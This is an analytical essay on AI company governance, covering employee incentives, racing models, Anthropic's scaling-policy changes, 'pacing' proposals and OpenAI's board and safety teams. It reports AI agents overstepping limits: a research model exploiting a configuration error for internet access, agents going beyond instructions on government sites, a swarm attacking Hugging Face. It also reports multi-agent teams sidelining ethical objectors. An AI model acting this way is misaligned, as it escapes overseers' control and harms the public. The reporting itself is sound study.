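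About 80% of those surveyed had taken at least one step to use AI responsibly. The most common step was protecting private data (47%). Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Six of the eight steps in the survey, including audits and adversarial testing, were more common among people who reported clear incentives for responsible use. The two exceptions were protecting data and documenting how a system works, which one person can do with few resources and without delaying a launch. Good intentions seem to be enough for steps like these, while steps that take more resources need the company's support.

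In the study, people whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. Odds differ from frequency, so if 5% of people without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply that just over 40% of people with one did, or more than eight times as many. The policies may not have caused the testing, since companies that already test their systems may be the ones that write policies. The answers are self-reported, many of the respondents worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, and Google paid for the research.

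Only 37% of the respondents named a lack of incentives as a problem, while 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. The two complaints may have the same cause, because a company can't easily reward something that nobody can define. The lower figure therefore may not count against the idea that rewards are to blame.

People with ethical or safety concerns can still win support in such a company by arguing that their work is useful to it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied professional ethicists in technology companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, the ethicists spent much of their time bargaining with product managers for resources and presented ethical safeguards as improvements to the product. Gao describes something similar at OpenAI, where alignment work gets "a huge boost" if its supporters can argue that it makes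 models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model already in use.

Research on why organisations give up on AI systems also suggests that an employee who wants to stop a project may get further by talking about lawsuits than about ethics. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature, surveyed practitioners and examined 91 published cases. They sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, technical trouble, limited resources, legal worries, feedback from people such as users and employees, and the organisation's own priorities and politics. They concluded that the deciding reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. In 85% of the published cases, the system was already in use when the organisation abandoned it, although a database of public incidents would miss most systems stopped earlier.

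The tactic works only for dangers that also threaten the company's business. Ana could probably win the argument about her model's missing logs if customers would be furious to learn of them. She would find it much harder to get time for a problem that might appear only in a model three generations later, because it doesn't affect customers yet. Gao thinks this is why so much research described as alignment is about the current product rather than AGI. He has some sympathy for the company, which has to put its resources into useful work to survive, and he says the same pressure has held back abstract research on making AI more capable. So the bias may be against speculative work in general, which includes much of the work on extinction.

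### Divided knowledge and responsibility

Suppose Ana knows that the model sometimes switches off its log. An engineer on another team knows that the company's monitoring software reads only that log. A saleswoman knows that the first customer is a hospital. None of them has seen anything alarming enough to stop a launch, but anyone who knew all three facts would want to stop it.

Kovarik suggests that a company could hide a danger by dividing it among teams that rarely talk to each other. The philosopher Säde Hormio points out that an organisation's design can create ignorance even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Gao doubts that deliberate separation has mattered much at AI companies so far, because he says they have seldom tried it and it would change few people's minds about extinction. But he also says that teams in a large company don't talk unless somebody makes them, and that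 even when they do, changing what they work on often takes a lot of effort from senior managers. If he is right, secrecy explains less than the ordinary difficulty of coordinating busy people.

Companies exercise more deliberate control over what their researchers publish. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules from about 2022, as they began to sell products and compete with each other. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher, perhaps the same person, said claims about how good AI would be had to clear "a much, much lower bar" than claims about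 its downsides.

The former employee said that the review also affects which projects people choose, because they avoid ones they expect to have trouble publishing. Suppose a researcher can choose between two six-month projects, and thinks one is certain to get through review and the other has an even chance. The second has to look twice as valuable to justify the same effort. A worrying result may then stay unknown even inside the company, because nobody did the experiment. This is the testimony of one or two anonymous people about one company, and some review is reasonable, since a paper can help rivals or criminals. But it would be hard to tell from the published papers how the review affects the choice of projects.

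Responsibility can get lost in the same way as information. Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers because engineers and ethicists believed that product managers made the decisions. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as following standards set higher up, and some assumed that a specialist team had dealt with the ethics. One said that so many teams handled a product before its release that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Conscientious people may therefore leave the decision to one another.

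Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested the effect of dividing work among AI agents in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same task either to a single agent or to a team of agents that ran on the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting assignments based on conduct that American regulators had alleged to be unlawful. One of these asked for a plan to make a regional bank more profitable, which the lender Countrywide Financial had once done by discriminating against some borrowers. The other two tasks involved writing software, including a program to recommend news articles when false articles attracted more views.

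In the consulting teams, AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a joint proposal. Another AI model then scored each proposal for ethics from 1 to 7, using principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams. This was partly because single agents refused the assignment more often, which earned them a perfect score. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still very large, at 2.27 points or 1.59 standard deviations. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical, by a smaller margin of 0.87 standard deviations. The teams did better on the business goals.

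The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, did it without considering those concerns. The narrow agents ignored the objectors' emails and later left the objectors off their own. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own design was more balanced.

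This is only an analogy for human companies. The agents had no careers, shares or friends to lose, and they couldn't resign or contact a journalist. Human specialists also learn far more about the rest of their company than these agents could from their emails, and the researchers had picked tasks that would tempt the agents. But without careers or shares at stake, ambition and greed can't explain the gap. Dividing the work was apparently enough for the group to lose a concern that the same model would have acted on alone.

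The experiment also gives some support to relying on better people, since the character of the members mattered in these teams as well as the structure. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a software task about treating hospital patients, though not in the one about news. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low even when it worked alone. When Shen and colleagues varied how many agents in a team had instructions to ignore ethics, teams with fewer of them produced more ethical proposals.

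### How people come to see less danger

So far Ana has kept her original opinion, whatever she did about it, but she may also lose it. In one form of this, which psychologists call ethical fading, people concentrate so hard on another goal, such as meeting a deadline, that they stop noticing a moral question. Ana might spend so many weeks asking whether the model will be ready by Thursday that she forgets to ask whether it should be released at all.

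The direct evidence for this among people who build AI is thin. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI systems. They described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection, and said that intentions to design responsibly weakened over time under vague policies and rapid development. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) also interviewed practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found, as quoted by Chappidi and Singh, that individual and team incentives were out of line with their organisations' mission statements. These interviews, and those with the ethicists and product managers, can show what people experienced, but people who agree to talk about ethics at work are probably unusually interested in it. Most of the interviewees were also dealing with problems such as bias and privacy, where the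 harm is easier to observe than the risk of extinction.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks more directly at frontier AI companies, comparing Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that under competitive pressure, ethical oversight can remain formally in place while losing its effect on decisions. But the study used only governance documents, public statements and published reports, and all four companies had already been through public controversies. It can therefore illustrate the pattern, but it can't show how common it is, or whether the people involved had changed their minds or were overruled.

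Ngo's account is better evidence of this because he has changed his mind. In 2026, after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board, Ngo wrote that he had gone to OpenAI partly because he thought he could make a difference to the future of AI. By his account, he did many things there because he was afraid of offending its executives, and he often made excuses for behaviour that contradicted the company's stated goals. He added that when the board removed Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed hard for his return because they were scared of losing their influence.

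Such excuses are a form of motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments for the conclusion they want to reach. Ana has reasons to want to believe that her company is careful. She likes her colleagues, she may own shares, and if it isn't careful, she has spent years making the world more dangerous.

Ngo goes much further, claiming that most people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic are significantly deceiving themselves about the impact of their work. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. His admission about himself is more convincing than his claim about the others, because it reflects badly on him and he saw it firsthand. He also has his own strategy to defend, and he doesn't say how he could tell self-deception from an honest disagreement about strategy.

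The disagreement is often about what would happen if the company failed. One commenter on Kovarik's post thought it had overlooked the many employees who sincerely support the risk, and that they matter at least as much as those who oppose it and can't stop it. These supporters believe that if their company went bankrupt, its power would pass to somebody less responsible. In their view, a successful company could lobby for good policies, take cheap safety measures that its replacement wouldn't bother with, and show the rest of the industry that those measures are cheap. The commenter found this reasonable for a company that would use its power well, but worried that so many people at so many companies believed it of their own.

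Employees of competing companies can't all be right to want their own company to survive unless the alternative is very bad. Suppose three companies differ in how responsible they are, and if any of them failed, the other two would take over its customers and staff. Employees of the most responsible company would be right to want it to survive. Employees of the least responsible one would be wrong to want the same for theirs, even if they were sincere. All three groups could be right only if a failed company's business would instead go to a fourth company that was worse than any of them.

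Selection makes such beliefs harder to correct, since people who stop believing in their company are more likely to leave it. Outsiders could provide a check, but many of them depend on the companies too. *Have we already lost?* raises the concern that Anthropic could fall into motivated thinking for the sake of profit or status, and says that, regrettably, the AI safety community no longer really exists independently of it. If Ana asks a friend in the field whether she is fooling herself, the friend may well work for the same company or hope to. She could instead write down, before Thursday, what her company would have to do to convince her that it was no better than its rivals, and reread the note whenever she finds herself defending the company.

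## Can leaders who want to slow down do so while rivals race?

Leaders of AI companies, like many of their employees, say they carry on because somebody worse would take their place if they held back. Suppose the executive at Ana's company agrees with all of her memo and has full authority to wait. The executive still has to consider a rival that is preparing its own model. Each company can pace or race, and the table shows how much a company's leaders value each outcome.

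| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own company paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **Own company races** | 5 | 1 |

If the rival paces, a company gets 5 points for racing and 3 for pacing, and if the rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for pacing. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does. The rival's leaders reason the same way, so both companies race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among the real companies.

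Now suppose that the leaders of both companies would feel terrible about racing against a rival that was holding back, because any disaster would then be their doing. If that feeling lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 2, pacing is better against a rival that paces, though racing is still better against one that races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both companies want to pace, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. If the executive thinks the rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pacing is better only if p is above one half.

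Good intentions therefore make an agreement possible, since neither company would want to break it as long as the other kept it. But two conscientious leaders will both race if each sees a 40% chance that the other will slow down, just as two ruthless leaders would. If only one leader is conscientious, the other will race regardless, so the conscientious one will race too.

The example assumes that leaders don't mind racing against a rival that is also racing, because the danger would exist anyway. If they minded it as much as racing against a rival that is pacing, racing would be worth 1 − 3 = −2, and they would pace even if the rival raced. So a lot depends on whether one company's restraint would reduce the danger or only change who causes it.

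### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Real companies have several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, as good as its own.

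Suppose that skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With n teams, each does best to choose

s = 1/(ne)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. At full enmity, two teams each choose 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the risk falls to zero with two teams but only to 60% with five. So the leaders' attitudes matter a great deal in this model, but the more rivals there are, the less goodwill achieves.

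Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If everyone's skill is public, the leading team's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity, e, because otherwise the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. At full enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead takes only 0.2 of the possible precautions. With two teams, the average lead is a third, so the average risk is 67% rather than 50%.

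These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, and its teams can't make agreements and don't answer to a government. Its result about information concerns how skilled the teams are, not how careful they are, so it isn't an argument for secrecy in general. In the assurance game, a company that could see its rival pacing would pace too. Publishing test scores might therefore make a race more dangerous, while letting outsiders inspect safety work might make it less so.

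### The promise to pause alone

A company could also slow down regardless of its rivals and accept falling behind. Anthropic promised something close to this in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model became able to, for example, help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards fell behind, the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

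Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a rewrite from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The recommendations for the industry are stricter. For instance, developers of AI that can automate research should be able to show that even the most powerful states couldn't steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

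Anthropic blamed a collective action problem for its decision to ease its safety restrictions. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The right-hand column of the table shows the same reasoning, since racing scores 1 and pacing scores 0 against a rival that races.

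When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It said the federal government had shown little interest in safety. It also said that one company might not be able to implement the strictest safeguards, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

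Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic was open about what it was dropping, and a lone pause could leave the field to less careful companies. But it also acknowledged that no such situation had yet arisen. It withdrew its promise to pause alone because keeping it looked likely to require a great sacrifice, and such a promise is most valuable when keeping it is that hard.

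Anthropic still makes two conditional promises. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or can't show that it is careful. If there are five competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of producing the evidence, the chance that all five will do so is only 59%.

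Conditional promises like these suit an assurance game because Anthropic is telling rivals that it will match their restraint, but the promises don't oblige anyone to hold back first. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, so restraint in a close race now depends mostly on its leaders' judgment.

### What Amodei proposed and how his rivals replied

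Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), seven months after the policy changed. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

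Amodei's plan had three steps. First, frontier AI companies would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to check their safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down but could let a company prove to its rivals that it had slowed. The second step is difficult even for leaders who trust each other, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver.

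How much the third step matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, because the country has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. American companies could do a lot among themselves if Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, but even perfect trust among them would not be nearly enough if Lifland is right.

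Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He said the shift towards safety would have downsides but be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026), and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed the July statement. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also backed the call (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

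Some of this support may have been self-interested. A company that is behind gains when everyone slows down, because the leader loses the most. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought Anthropic was winning the race at the time, which would help explain its rivals' support.

But Karpf's main complaint is that the plan favours Anthropic. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but objects that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also objects that the plan would let the industry regulate itself, and thinks Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making everyone adopt tests it already runs. This criticism applies more to the evaluators and the tests than to a limit on the rate of progress, which would hold back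 the leading company at least as much as anyone else. It does show why rivals might find it hard to trust Amodei even if he is sincere. A leader who wants to prevent a disaster and one who wants to protect a lead would both propose common rules, so rivals can't easily tell them apart.

### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei (2026) thinks companies can change the payoffs in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says Anthropic can change what its rivals want by showing that responsible practices are possible and making them an advantage in the market, which he calls a "race to the top". His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

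This could work even if most applicants care mainly about pay and colleagues, because companies compete fiercely for a small number of top researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so his account is the only evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it "a cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. A better test would be to ask people who turned Anthropic down, or recruiters at rival companies, what had changed and why.

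The evidence that companies copy each other's published policies is stronger. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example may well have helped, but the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the two companies might have written something anyway. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But lawmakers mainly adopted a requirement that companies write and publish a framework. That burdens companies much less than a pause would, and Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause.

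The clearest case of one leader following another is Altman's promise to admit evaluators. He matched a specific commitment within hours and credited Amodei with the idea. But a promise is easier to match than a delay, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack, which may also explain his decision.

Amodei admits that a race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that this isn't worth doing if even the best practices are far from good enough. Amodei has to believe that careful work can make the risk very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Anthropic's example could be worth some acceleration if he is right about the risk, but if not,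 the better practices may only make a dangerous race look respectable.

### What the companies have done since September

Altman and Amodei have both reported delays since they called for pacing. In late September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI later attributed the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI cut off such access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they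 found.

Training resumed on 1 October, within a week of the announcement. OpenAI showed that it would stop its most valuable work when something went wrong, and it said it expected to do so again. But it was responding to its own failure, and a pause of about a week is short even in a close race. Reuters reported the restart only on 23 October, so a rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI could have stayed slow for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

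Anthropic's delay was longer, and no security incident prompted it. Amodei said in his November essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Training moved from November to January, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would have used up nearly half of it.

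The delay probably does much less to slow progress towards dangerous AI. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. But Anthropic delayed mainly to improve security and alignment, so it would be better to judge the delay by how much those improve by January, which outsiders can't yet do.

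Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, so the wait he will accept without his rivals is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one he thinks everyone should observe. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while applying the longer wait to all companies would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even a modest rule for the whole industry would cause a delay several times as long as one company's restraint would.

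On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Landymore reported. That is a stronger promise than Amodei's 14 days, but it doesn't restrict OpenAI until someone there decides that a particular model would break it.

### Can a company at the frontier afford to slow down?

Investors may keep a company from slowing down even before its rivals overtake it. Only large investors and technology companies can supply the money and computing power needed to train the best models, and they do so because they expect a profit. A company that gave up much of that profit for safety would lose their support and fall behind. On this argument, the market selects companies much as hiring selects employees, and only those that put profit first remain at the frontier, whatever their founders intended.

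The sums involved make this plausible. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Investors paying that much expect enormous growth. Karpf notes that the company had been preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

But the argument holds only if investors insist on maximum profit and can punish anything less. Anthropic's new shareholders invested two months after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, so they were either willing to accept some restraint or didn't expect it to cost them much. They have little power to replace him, because a trust elects most of the board, but they can refuse to fund the next purchase of computing power. A company also needs only enough money to keep up with its rivals, not the maximum it could make, and careful work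 can pay for itself when customers want a model they can trust.

AI companies appear able to survive short interruptions. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and Anthropic still reached its $1.3 trillion valuation five months later. This is some evidence that a leading company could survive a voluntary delay of a few weeks, although the government also restricted OpenAI's models around that time, which limited how many customers Anthropic could lose. A year without a new model would do far more damage, since customers could move to a better product and investors could follow them. No company could sustain Lifland's many years of slowdown alone.

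## What happened when safety-minded people held formal power?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic themselves chose to delay training in 2026. Both companies have also given other people formal power over their executives, so that safety would not depend entirely on what the executives wanted. The most famous use of such power came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

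On paper, OpenAI's board was very strong. Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, whose directors owed their duty to its mission and not to investors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders who held no equity (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever and the outsiders together had four of the six votes, which was a majority.

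In public, the directors said little except that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it would hire both men to lead a new AI team, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By the most widely reported count, 738 of about 770 employees (96%) signed. Sutskever was one of them, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

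The letter solved the collective action problem that stops Ana's colleagues from refusing to work on a release, but it did so in favour of the chief executive. People who refuse normally have a lot to lose. Here Microsoft had promised everyone a job, so employees would lose little by leaving and might lose a lot by staying at an OpenAI without Altman. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many may also have signed out of loyalty, or out of anger at a decision that nobody would explain to them. Their money, their loyalty and their colleagues all gave them reason to sign, so it's impossible to tell from the signatures which mattered most.

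One reading is that the board acted lawfully but incentives defeated it. No court or regulator said it had exceeded its powers. It lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Toner and McCauley drew this lesson in The Economist in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

The other reading is that the board acted badly and failed to explain its decision. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The review found that the directors had the right to remove Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI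 published only a summary of the review. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed as interim chief executive, had also said that the decision was not due to any specific disagreement over safety.

Sutskever's later testimony supports parts of both readings. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. So the board had far more material than it revealed. But he also said that most of the evidence had come from one executive, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. Murati herself signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he hadn't expected employees to feel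 strongly either way.

The dispute about trust also concerned safety, because a board can't judge whether a model is safe to release if it can't believe what the chief executive tells it. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported one such case, in which Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the company's safety board. When Murati asked the top lawyer, he didn't know where Altman had got that idea. If this account is accurate, dishonesty could have let a model skip a safety review without anyone arguing against safety.

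The directors' mistakes probably made the staff's incentives more powerful. If employees had read the memo on the Friday, they would have had something to weigh against the share sale. Without it, they had only a vague accusation to weigh against a lot of money and a popular boss. Full disclosure might have won over some of the staff, but is unlikely to have won over most of them. When executives warned that the dismissal could destroy the company, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible statement of the directors' legal duty, but the people whose work and savings were in the company were never likely to accept it.

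### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

Sutskever lost his board seat but still officially led a safety team, Superalignment. He and Jan Leike had started it in July 2023, and it aimed to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Such a computing budget can matter as much as a veto, because researchers can't test safety methods on large models without one.

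The team apparently never got close to its 20%. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, moving its remaining members and work to other groups.

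The promise was loosely worded. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in a year, a fifth of the July 2023 total would be 5% of what it had in July 2024, so the company could have kept its word while giving the team a small and shrinking share. Kahn's sources said people inside OpenAI were confused about what the 20% meant, but that the team received less than promised on any interpretation. The sources were anonymous, and some probably had grievances, but Leike complained publicly about the same shortage.

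Leike and Sutskever could decide what their researchers worked on, but they could not make anyone give them the chips. Whoever allocated the chips had to choose between a safety project that might produce results years later and a product that customers were waiting for. A more senior advocate probably would not have helped, since Sutskever was already one of the most senior people in the company and, for the first few months, a director as well.

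Later teams didn't last either. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left OpenAI, the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team it had set up about sixteen months earlier. Companies often reorganise, and OpenAI has continued to do alignment research elsewhere, so disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its work. But management could disband these teams when it chose.

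### What OpenAI's foundation can block

In May 2024, within two weeks of dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board. Altman was one of the first members but left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter became chair.

The committee became more important when OpenAI changed its structure. In December 2024 the company proposed that the non-profit give up control of the business, own shares in it and give money to charity. OpenAI abandoned this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Under the arrangement that took effect in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general also lets the committee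 halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The committee has real authority to stop a single release without removing the chief executive. This power is better suited to safety than the one the board used in 2023, when directors who were worried about a model had no obvious way to act on that worry short of dismissing him. Staff are much less likely to threaten a mass resignation over a two-month delay than over his dismissal.

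To use its power, though, the committee has to overrule the person who makes the final decision on release. According to Stokel-Walker, that is Altman or someone he designates, after OpenAI's internal advisory group has assessed the model and recommended safeguards. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board, though Christiano can attend meetings of the company's board. This keeps them at a distance from the business, but it also means that neither can vote on the company board's decisions.

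The foundation also has its own financial interest. Its 26% stake loses $26 billion whenever OpenAI's value falls by $100 billion. This can matter even if nobody on the board is greedy, because a director who wanted to spend the money on curing diseases could sincerely believe that a delay would lead to deaths.

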